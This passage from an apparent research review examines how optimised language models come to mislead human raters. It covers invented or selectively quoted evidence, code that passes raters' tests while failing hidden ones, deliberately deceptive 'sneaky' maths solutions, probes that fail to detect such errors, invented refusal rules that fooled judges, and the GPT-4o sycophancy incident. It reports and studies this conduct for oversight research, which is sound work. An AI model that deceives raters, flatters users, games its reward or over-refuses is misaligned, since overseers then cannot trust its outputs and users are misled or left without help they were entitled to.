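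Wen and colleagues measured the false approval rate only on questions that both policies got wrong, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain the rise. Each setting had about 100 such questions. If each output received one rating, which is roughly what 150 hours allows, each rise has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. All three rises are then clearly above zero, but their size is uncertain.

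Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific scorer, 76% with the general one, and nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible raters could not have produced the result. Raters did not try less hard after optimisation. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both policies. On the programming task, where they had up to 600 seconds per program, they spent an average of 558 seconds on programs from the optimised policy and 540 on those from the starting policy. They also wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the optimised policy's programs. Checking how long raters spend is a common way to monitor their work, but it would not have revealed the rise in errors here.

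The researchers also ran a control in which they rewarded the policy for true correctness: the right answer in the reading task, and passing all the hidden tests in the programming task. On 160 of the same questions, correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false approval rate rose far less than under the original reward. The reading policy was not rewarded for explaining its answers well, and its unconvincing arguments often led raters to answer that they were unsure. On programs, raters became more confident and better calibrated. The control makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning itself, rather than the choice of reward, had caused the damage.

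### How wrong outputs won approval

Before optimisation, the reading policy already invented evidence, but often badly. Its quotations could be irrelevant or support the other answer, and some of its arguments switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other. Optimisation removed many of these giveaways. For a question about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals, the optimised policy supported the wrong answer with an invented quotation full of economic figures. The rater agreed, explaining that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

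Other arguments quoted real lines selectively. One question about a science fiction story asked whether its rulers, the Belphins, were robots or an alien race. The optimised policy wrongly argued for aliens, quoting lines from the story about travel between the stars, and the rater wrote that the argument had given the evidence needed. A rater who looks up a genuine quotation confirms only that it appears in the story, and three minutes is too short to read enough of the rest to find that it contradicts the argument.

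In programming, the clearest example is a pair of wrong programs for the same problem. The starting policy's program passed 58.3% of the hidden tests but failed the first test a rater tried. The optimised policy's program passed only 26.8% of the hidden tests, yet it passed every test its rater wrote. Raters typically wrote three to five tests in such cases, and the optimised policy had never seen them. It had learned to pass the two easiest hidden tests, so it also passed the easy tests that raters thought of.

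The optimised programs were also harder to read. The wrong ones had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on running tests, a check that optimisation had already weakened. Experienced raters liked to start by scanning for lines that might crash on unusual inputs, such as a lookup past the end of a list. The optimised policy wrote fewer such lines, but its programs were not correct any more often.

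Wen and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect the wrong programs, but it did little better than chance on the optimised policy. A similar probe had been almost perfect at detecting bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. Success against deliberately planted deception is therefore poor evidence that a detector will work on errors that arise during optimisation.

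### A fault in the training set-up

The study's most important claim was that misleading outputs had arisen from "standard, innocuous practices". Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. While trying to extend the work, they re-ran the reading task with the general scorer and reproduced the original result, in which the score rose while accuracy fell slightly. But they also found that each optimised policy gave the same letter, either "A" or "B", about 98% of the time. The published starting model already answered "B" to 88.5% of questions.

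A likely explanation is that the training code cut every story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, before passing it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set lacked the information needed to answer the question. Neither the general nor the task-specific scorer was given any of the story during optimisation, and the task-specific one had also been trained without the stories.

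A policy in this position usually cannot work out the right answer, and its scorer cannot identify one. Training can still make the policy's arguments sound more convincing, which would account for invented quotations and neat, consistent reasoning. The original paper does not explain this. Its appendix lists the scorer's inputs without the story, but it lists the policy's inputs the same way, so most readers would have taken the list for shorthand.

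Chandna and colleagues then ran a corrected version in which both the policy and the scorer received the whole story. This required a model that accepts longer inputs, so they replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B. They also had the policy reason before answering, and rewrote the scorer's instructions. The score and the accuracy now rose together, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

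Because several things had changed at once, the researchers ran another version with the new model and instructions but the same text missing as before. Accuracy stayed near chance, which shows that access to the story accounted for most of the gain. They also concluded that reward hacking had already disappeared in this version, because accuracy no longer fell as the score rose. That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the original finding was that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same, which one would also expect to appear during training as a rising score with flat accuracy.

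The new scorer instructions also complicate the comparison because they included a rule to distrust any quotation that did not match the story word for word. This precaution is sensible, but it removes the reward for one of the main tactics that had misled raters, so a developer whose scorer lacks such a check might see less improvement.

In their critique, Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the original study's three settings and did not repeat any of the human ratings. For the programming task, they found a milder version of the same fault. The study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that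 this study shows how strongly the incentive operates in normal training.

#### The original researchers' reply

In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers defend both features of the set-up. They say that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that many companies cannot afford long inputs, although the largest laboratories may be able to. They say they deliberately left the story out of the scorer's input to represent people who have too little time to check a long text. They call the policy a "model organism", a model built to show a behaviour so that others can study it, and maintain that it shows unintended deception. They accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line between intended and unintended.

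The scorer had less information than either group of people it was meant to represent. The raters in the study had the passage and could at least search it for a quotation, and the people the task-specific scorer learned from had no time limit. The defence of the scorer is still partly right, because a hurried rater can't check most of a long passage, and a scorer that learns from such raters inherits the weakness.

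The defence of the shortened stories is less persuasive. The fault may well have been unintended, since a developer can easily inherit a bad default from training software, but that doesn't mean it was typical. A developer who wanted a policy to answer questions about stories would normally make sure it could read them, and most would investigate a policy that gave the same letter nearly every time.

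### Which claims survive

The critique does not undermine the claim that these outputs misled these raters. The researchers measured this directly, using blind ratings and an answer key, and how a policy came to write its arguments does not change whether people believed them. Raters who had the passage in front of them and money at stake approved about two thirds of the wrong answers.

The reading task is now weak evidence that ordinary training produces misleading outputs. In the only setting that anyone corrected, optimisation made the policy substantially more accurate. Nobody showed the corrected policy's outputs to raters, though, so the 28% of its answers that were still wrong may or may not have become more persuasive. Accuracy and the false approval rate can rise together. Suppose raters approve 75% of correct answers throughout, while accuracy rises from 49% to 72% and the false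 approval rate rises from 47% to 70%. Overall approval then rises from 61% to 74%. A quick check would correctly show an improvement, but it would not show that raters now approve a larger share of the wrong answers.

The control run also suggests that missing text alone is not enough to produce misleading arguments. If the control used the same shortened stories, as seems likely, then a policy that often could not know the answer still did not learn to persuade people when persuasion was not rewarded. The misleading arguments in the reading task came from combining a policy that lacked information with a scorer that could not check facts.

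The programming result has held up better, but it supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. Its scorer was a rule that checked two easy inputs, and few developers with 34 tests available would train on only two. The experiment is still a fair model of a common situation, in which the scorer can check no more than a hurried person can and nobody has a better test. Optimisation then selects for errors that the scorer and the rater share, and the theory of shared error predicts that a quick check will fail in that case. An experiment with two 7-billion-parameter models cannot show how often real training runs are in that situation, which depends on the scorers that developers use.

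### When correct answers become hard to check

Raters can become less able to evaluate a policy's outputs even if nothing in its reward favours persuasion. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. In one run, they rewarded the policy only for reaching the correct final answer, which a program could verify. Accuracy rose to a high level, but the solutions grew longer because the policy began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

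The researchers then asked 75 people to judge solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds per solution. Raters had to decide whether the whole solution was valid, not just whether the final answer was right. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training. The researchers capped each rater's work at four hours to limit practice and fatigue, and did not tell raters whether their verdicts were right. Pay depended only on finishing the task. After excluding four raters who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements.

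OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that raters could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. On solutions from 3,000 and 7,000 steps into training for correctness, they made nearly twice as many errors and took longer to reach correct verdicts. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not solve reliably, which are the ones where a developer most needs a human check.

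The time limit contributes to this. Forty-five seconds may be enough to check a short derivation, but if the solution doubles in length, a rater has half as long for each line. A developer who keeps the limit fixed as outputs grow unintentionally makes the check less thorough. This could happen with any policy whose outputs get longer during training, which is common.

Both this result and the control run of Wen and colleagues suggest that a reward covering only the answer does nothing to keep the explanation useful. They appear to conflict because the control run's reward for true correctness did little harm to raters' judgement. Poor explanations left raters unsure in the reading task and led them into errors in mathematics. The programs were different because raters inspected, and could run, the same output that earned the reward.

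### Training a policy to be checkable

Kirchner and colleagues proposed a remedy in which a strong policy has to convince a much weaker scorer. They call the policy a prover and the scorer a verifier. In the main experiment, the scorer's training had taken a thousandth of the policy's computation. The aim is a pair of models with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the policy's solutions are correct, and the scorer accepts them.
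- **Soundness:** the scorer rejects every incorrect solution that any policy of the same kind could produce.

A perfectly sound scorer would have no exploit for the policy to find. No real scorer is perfectly sound, so the researchers measured how hard it was to find a solution that fooled the scorer.

Training alternates between the two models. First the scorer learns to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones. Then the policy trains in two roles, which its instructions assign at random. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that convince the scorer, and in the sneaky role, incorrect solutions that convince the scorer. If V′ is the scorer's rating of a solution minus the average for its batch, the reward is

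V′, if V′ is positive and the solution fits the role

−V′, if V′ is positive and the solution does not fit the role

−1, if V′ is zero or negative

The successful deceptions then go into the scorer's training data for the next round, so that the same trick no longer works. Over several rounds, the policy in its sneaky role needed more and more training to find a convincing wrong solution.

A scorer with only a ten-thousandth of the policy's training computation made the process unstable and the solutions poor. One as large as the policy led to accurate solutions that people struggled to follow, perhaps because the policy could then predict the scorer's mistakes too easily.

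Human raters took no part in this training, so the researchers could test whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. With solutions from the helpful role, raters working under the same 45-second limit became faster and more accurate from round to round, and by the end they judged the policy's solutions as accurately as the starting model's.

| Solutions from | Policy's accuracy | Raters' accuracy in 45 seconds |
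|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Lowest | High |
| Training for correct answers only | Highest | Lower, with nearly twice as many errors |
| Helpful role, final round | In between | About the same as for the starting model |

This is the best evidence in these experiments that a developer can keep quick checks useful by changing the training. The evidence is limited because the mathematics was easy, every problem had a known answer, and the researchers tried only one data set.

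#### Solutions written to deceive

The evidence about the sneaky role is much weaker. It comes from a pilot study with ten raters, who had one minute per solution. They judged most of the deceptive solutions correctly, but their accuracy fell in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could also have changed their accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed for this reason.

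The published examples make the fall believable. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. An early deceptive solution gets Shawna's age right but then states that 5 times 9 is 36. A later one calculates Shawna's age as 3 times 5 and her father's as 5 times 15. Every multiplication in it is correct, so a rater who checks only the arithmetic will find nothing wrong. To catch the error, the rater has to reread the question and notice that the 5 used for Shawna's age is the multiplier for her father's age.

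These solutions also came from a policy instructed to add a subtle flaw and hide it. They show that errors which get past a small model can also become harder for people to spot, but not that a policy would write such errors without a reward for being wrong.

The pilot included a procedure closer to ordinary training against a learned scorer. The researchers rewarded a policy purely for convincing the scorer until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then retrained the scorer and repeated the process. Raters' accuracy did not differ significantly between rounds. The researchers did not compare it with raters' accuracy on the starting model's answers, so it is unclear whether this kind of training made errors harder for people to spot.

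### The cost of being checkable

OpenAI reported that training for checkability kept only about half the improvement gained from training for correct answers. Researchers call the difference a legibility tax. A developer under commercial pressure may not want to accept this loss, so the practical value of training for checkability depends partly on whether the loss can be avoided.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, divide the work between two models. One, the solver, is trained only to get the right answer. The other, the translator, rewrites the solver's work so that a small scorer can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested a similar separation to get around the legibility tax.

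The experiment used Llama-2-7B-chat for the solver and translator and a scorer of 1.5 billion parameters, again on grade-school mathematics.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single policy, trained as in the earlier method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The comparison with the single policy probably exaggerates the benefit, because that policy could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low accuracy.

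A faithful translator could mislead raters who rely on a quick check. When the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems, the translator has to present the wrong answer, and a model that is good at clear explanations might do so persuasively. The reward partly guards against this because, when the solver is wrong, it is lower for a version that the scorer finds especially convincing than for one that is barely more convincing than average. This safeguard needs the correct answer during training, and it discourages only what convinces the small scorer. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, so it is unknown whether raters would find more of the solver's mistakes in them or approve them more readily because they are easier to read.

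## Whether more time, expertise or assistance improves the judgement

A developer can give raters more time, hire raters who know the subject, or provide a tool that points out possible faults. Unlike training for checkability, these measures leave the policy's outputs unchanged.

### What a few more minutes buy

The clearest comparison of hurried and unhurried readers comes from *QuALITY*, the collection of reading questions that Wen and colleagues used. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected answers to the same four-option questions with and without a time limit.

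In the timed version, annotators could study the question and options for as long as they liked, then had 40 seconds to skim or search a passage of about 5,000 tokens and 5 more seconds to answer. They got 48.2% right, compared with 25% for guessing. In the untimed version, annotators read the whole passage and answered all 20 of its questions, and 91.2% of their answers matched the final key. That figure is slightly inflated because their own answers helped to set the key. In a fairer test, the majority answer of three readers new to the passage was right on 93.5% of 367 questions. The annotators for both versions had passed the same reading test, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the gap.

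Pang and colleagues used this gap to define difficulty, counting a question as hard if most hurried annotators got it wrong but unhurried readers agreed on one clear answer. Half of the 6,737 questions are hard. The majority answer from three unhurried readers was right on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the others.

These results probably overstate how much haste reduces accuracy on ordinary questions, because the question writers were in effect optimising against a quick check. They earned a bonus for each clear question that most hurried annotators got wrong. Even so, hurried annotators' accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they learned better ways to search. Practice may therefore have raised accuracy by up to 19 points without any extra time.

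Careful reading also takes less time per judgement when a rater makes many judgements about the same text. The untimed annotators spent 50 to 60 minutes on each passage, which is under three minutes per question. A developer could save time in the same way by having a rater read one lease and then judge 20 summaries of it, but these would be weaker evidence about a policy than summaries of 20 different leases.

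Slightly extending the time limit may not improve judgement. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in a pilot with two-option reading-comprehension questions. Accuracy hardly changed, and was if anything slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. In the main experiment, with a 90-second limit, most raters answered before time ran out, and those who took longer on average were no more accurate.

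At first sight this conflicts with the speed-accuracy trade-off, the tendency of faster decisions to be less accurate. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, describes this tendency in animals from insects to primates. The usual explanation, which *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* sets out, is that accurate decisions need more information and information takes time to gather. An invented example shows what this explanation assumes. Suppose each minute of reading gives a rater one independent clue, which on average favours the right verdict by half a standard deviation. If the clues are normally distributed and the rater adds them up, the probability of a correct verdict after t minutes is

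P(correct) = Φ(0.5 · √t)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The rater is right 69% of the time after one minute, 84% after four and 98% after 16.

The formula assumes that every minute brings a useful clue. In a long passage the decisive sentences may all be in one place, so a second minute of searching may add nothing, while reading the whole passage reveals the right verdict. Clues may also favour the wrong verdict, as they do when a policy has learned to quote selectively. If they do so by the same half a standard deviation, accuracy falls from 31% after one minute to 16% after four.

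### When errors are rare

Raters may also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the best-known experiment, in which Wolfe and others varied how often a target appeared in a visual search. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

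One explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before they report something they seldom see. In signal detection theory this is a shift in criterion, and *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect in these terms. People may also get used to answering "no" and do so too quickly, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes.

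If the same miss rates applied to AI outputs, raters would overestimate how much a repair had helped. Suppose half of a policy's outputs contain an exploit, and a repair reduces this to 1%. Raters would report the exploit in 46.5% of outputs before the repair (0.5 × 0.93) and in 0.7% afterwards (0.01 × 0.70). The exploit would be 50 times rarer, but the reported rate would fall by a factor of 66. The false approval rates in the experiments with answer keys might also be higher if errors were rarer. About half of the answers in the reading task of Wen and colleagues were wrong, and Kirchner and colleagues showed raters equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.

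Slowing people down does not stop them from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and others tried, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test images with known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

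There are good reasons to expect a similar effect with AI outputs. The low-prevalence effect appears in searches for letters, weapons, tumours and road hazards, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too. Older vigilance research used signals that appeared briefly and vanished, but in medical screening, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the image stays in view until the examiner moves on. A text also stays in view until the reader moves on.

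But these experiments tested visual search, where people usually know what the target looks like. A rater reading a summary may not know what kind of error to expect, and has to follow an argument while looking for errors. Pressing "no" too quickly matters less when each verdict takes minutes, and a rater who chooses the better of two outputs can't answer "nothing wrong". The size of the effect in visual search is therefore a poor guide to its size in reading, but a developer can measure the effect in reading by mixing outputs with known errors into the sample at different rates.

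### What experts notice

Extra time does little to help a rater who would not recognise the error. *Style Over Substance* (2023) compares expert and crowd raters on the same answers, some with deliberate faults. Crowd raters rated short, correct answers 963 for accuracy and short answers with several major factual errors 955. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means they would prefer the correct answer about 51% of the time. Experts were good, though not perfect, at finding the factual errors.

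Expertise did not remove every weakness. Both groups struggled to notice spelling and grammar mistakes, and the experts preferred longer answers more strongly when judging helpfulness. A policy that learned to pad its answers might therefore please experts more than it pleases the crowd.

Tone affects how many errors raters find. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested this by giving a model hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority. Annotators underestimated the rate of factual errors and were less likely to spot them in assertive answers. They also rated assertive answers slightly higher for overall quality, and the least assertive ones lowest. Confident tone is therefore a plausible source of shared error.

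Experienced people can miss many errors even when they spend most of an hour looking. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review code from ChatGPT. The contractors took about 50 minutes per review and could run the code and look things up, but they still missed many bugs that language models found. The researchers attribute this mainly to short reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

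### Critiques written by a model

A model-written critique lists possible faults in an output, so the rater can check these instead of searching for faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this on summaries that answered a question about a passage. Labellers had no time limit, and some saw eight critiques from a model while others saw none.

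To measure whether labellers found real faults, the study used misleading summaries that people had written to contain a hard-to-detect flaw. Labellers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of five points. The critiques had little effect on how long labellers took.

Labellers also reported some faults that were not there. The writer of each misleading summary judged 71% of the criticisms from assisted labellers to be valid, against 73% from unassisted labellers. Assisted labellers made more criticisms of both kinds. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and these figures imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Assistance therefore added roughly one invalid criticism for every two valid ones. Even with assistance and unlimited time, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

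McAleese and colleagues trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, from a model in the GPT-4 family. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code, described each one, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers did. People who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone. They also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT did on its own.

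There is a direct trade-off between finding faults and inventing them. CriticGPT's final critique was the one, out of 28 candidates, that maximised

score from a reward model + bonus × number of highlighted passages

A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false ones. McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance would make the best training data. The balance also matters for validating a scorer, because invented faults lower the ratings of good outputs and can make a sound scorer look unreliable.

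The critic also helped to find problems in work that people had already approved. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had marked "flawless". Where it reported a problem, contractors who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% group included only answers the critic had flagged, and a critique might also lead a contractor to see a fault that isn't there.

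CriticGPT is itself a policy optimised against a learned scorer, so it could learn to write critiques that merely sound perceptive. As a safeguard during training, contractors saw a description of the known bug while they rated critiques, which made it easier to tell which critiques had found a real problem. A developer who trains a critic on ordinary outputs, whose faults are not known in advance, lacks this protection.

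### Debate

In a debate, two advocates argue for different answers and a judge decides which is right. In theory, each advocate has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. Human experiments have given mixed results, largely because they differ in what the judge can read and what they compare debate with.

Parrish and colleagues gave raters 90 seconds with the whole passage. Some also saw short extracts that human writers had chosen to support each answer, and some saw the extracts together with written arguments. The extracts improved accuracy, but the arguments did not improve it further. The researchers then added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes per judgement. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports 74.8% correct answers without arguments and 72.2% with arguments and counter-arguments,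 a difference that was not statistically significant.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) kept the passage from the judge altogether. The debaters, most of them from a university debating team, could show the judge short verified quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 74% of the time. To represent limited time, the researchers scored each judge by

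log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 · (number of extra rounds)

An extra round was worthwhile only if it improved the judgement enough, for example by raising the probability of the right answer from 80% to 83%. In a third of the debates that were misjudged, the judge had stopped too early. When GPT-4 replaced the human advocates, debate was no better than a single adviser.

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results with AI debaters. Human judges who could not see the passage answered correctly 60% of the time unaided, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate.

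These results are compatible. Debate helped judges who had no document and would otherwise have relied on one untrustworthy adviser, but it did not help raters who could search the document themselves. Someone checking lease summaries has the lease, so the null results are closer to that case. However, the arguments in those studies came from people writing in one or two rounds, not from a modern model.

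A study with a more recent model found a smaller benefit. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while the accuracy of judges who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

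The change after debate was statistically significant, but the evidence that debate helped is weaker than that suggests. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the other. With groups this small, chance could explain both the gap between 57.6% and 50% and the nine-point difference between the two final results. The debate group also happened to start lower, and judges who just guessed again would have tended to move back towards 50%.

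The study also found that combining judges' independent votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, whereas letting judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy. Verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were 74.0% accurate, compared with 61.3% for all verdicts. But a developer who keeps only confident verdicts may discard the outputs that are hardest to check.

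*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an earlier experiment on disputed claims about COVID-19. People reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, and language models that imitated people of particular backgrounds reached 78.5%. Carro and colleagues found no such consistent advantage for AI judges, some of which became less accurate after a debate.

### More research, more confidence

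Help can also make raters more confident without making them more accurate. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was to be right, then saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning. The researchers told them, correctly, that the model was usually but not always right. Participants then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4 to help people check its answer.

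Participants got 74% right without the list and 73% with it. They would have got 75% by always agreeing with the model. After their research they were more confident in the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong and even when they earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people treated evidence for any part of the model's reasoning as evidence for its conclusion. Participants' confidence rose less when the model was wrong, so they did resist wrong answers to some extent.

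Ten other people answered the questions by searching the web without seeing the model's answer. They also averaged 73%, but their individual results varied two to three times as much as those in the two main groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study. This is only suggestive with so few people, but it fits the idea that seeing the model's answer before doing the research moved everyone's accuracy closer to the model's. Raters might avoid some of this effect by doing their research before they read the policy's answer, and by never seeing the score.

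An earlier experiment in the same paper is more encouraging. In it, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about similar problems for a median of seven minutes each. Half first read arguments for both answers. They were not significantly more accurate overall, but they were more accurate when the model was wrong. The latter result matters more for testing a scorer because it means a lower false approval rate, but it came from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating.

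The way people caught the model's mistakes is a reason for caution. In 72 conversations, someone reached the right answer although the model had been wrong when asked directly. In 40 of these, the person got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer by questioning it in different ways, or did both. A more consistent model would give people fewer chances to do this, and optimisation can make a model more consistent. Training Wen and colleagues' reading policy, for example, removed many of the arguments that switched sides halfway through.

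### Was the help tested under optimisation pressure?

A critique or debate may help raters judge ordinary outputs but fail once a policy has been optimised to win approval from raters who use it. Most of these experiments did not test for this.

| Experiment | Comparison | With the help | Pressure to convince the assisted rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, critiques | 27% of planted flaws found | 45% | None from training, but people hid the flaws on purpose |
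| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn debate | 74.8% correct | 72.2% | Writers earned bonuses when judges chose their side |
| Michael and colleagues, human debate | 74% with one adviser | 84% | Debaters competed for judges' confidence |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debate | 78% with one adviser | 88% | Best-of-16 selection by a simulated judge |
| Recchia and colleagues, research list | 74% correct | 73% | None |
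| Carro and colleagues, AI debate | 41.3% before the debate | 57.6% | Instructions to argue, no training |

Khan and colleagues came closest to a proper test. They generated several arguments at each turn and kept the one that a judge model rated most persuasive. When they varied the strength of this selection with AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because selection helped the debater with the correct answer more than the one with the wrong answer. With a single adviser, however, accuracy fell as the adviser became more persuasive. Selecting for persuasiveness can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether somebody has an incentive to point out the errors.

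That result is promising for debate, but best-of-16 applies only light optimisation pressure, and reinforcement learning can apply much more. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that trained models by debate. Wells and others used a weaker AI judge and improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and others found less reward hacking than with a standard method that uses AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work on four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

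The missing experiment on critiques is to train a policy against a scorer built from critique-assisted ratings, then measure how often assisted raters approve the policy's wrong outputs. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal test would compare policies trained with and without critique assistance, and say it was too expensive. Contractors had selected the bugs in their study to be harder than usual for critics, but nobody had trained a policy to produce them.

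### An assistant with the scorer's weaknesses

The assistant and the scorer are often similar language models, so they may make the same mistakes, and the assistant could then lead raters to repeat the scorer's errors. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the invented refusal rules worked on two different judges, and a critic built from either judge might have praised the refusals.

The model of scorer error from the theory section shows how much an assistant can improve or worsen raters' judgement. In that model, quality has variance 1, and the shared and scorer-only errors each have variance 0.5. A useful assistant helps raters notice some of the shared errors, while a harmful one persuades them that some of the scorer-only errors are good work. The table compares the two for outputs with a score of 2 and a true quality of 1.

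| Assistant | Average rating | Correlation of ratings with scores | Share of the gap revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.87 | 50% |
| Exposes 0.3 of the shared error variance | 1.2 | 0.77 | 80% |
| Exposes 0.1, but wins raters over to 0.3 of the scorer-only variance | 1.7 | 0.92 | 30% |

The harmful assistant makes the scorer look better by bringing human ratings closer to its scores. A developer therefore can't choose an assistant by how well assisted ratings agree with the scorer, and needs outputs with known errors to tell helpful assistants from harmful ones.

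However, similar models do not share every error. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, the same model wrote both the summaries and the critiques. Labellers found fault with 78% of the summaries when they had the critiques, compared with 54% when they didn't, so the model could point out faults that it had failed to avoid. Further tests suggested that it could also identify some flawed answers without being able to explain the flaw. If a critic model reports no flaw, that is therefore only weak evidence that the output is sound.

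The objection is strongest against an assistant that gives a verdict or defends an output, because a rater who cannot check the reasoning can only trust it. It is weaker against one that points to evidence. If the assistant flags a contradiction between clause 31 and the summary, the rater can read the clause in a few seconds, so a false alarm wastes little time. The reading experiments of Parrish and colleagues fit this distinction, since raters benefited from extracts that showed them where to look but not from arguments about what to conclude. Extracts can still mislead if the assistant chooses them selectively.

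## Evidence from deployed systems

A company that sells a chatbot trains it against many reward signals at once, checks it before a deadline and then releases it to millions of people. Users' reactions can reveal mistakes that every earlier check missed.

The evidence from deployed systems consists of case reports, which limits what it can prove. Companies do not release a second version, trained without the suspect reward, as a control. They choose what to publish, and often explain a failure only once the public knows about it. If raters, staff and users all overlook a failure, it goes unreported, so the public record cannot show how common such failures are.

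### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

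OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
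| Tests on fixed data sets before release | Generally good, but no release test tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
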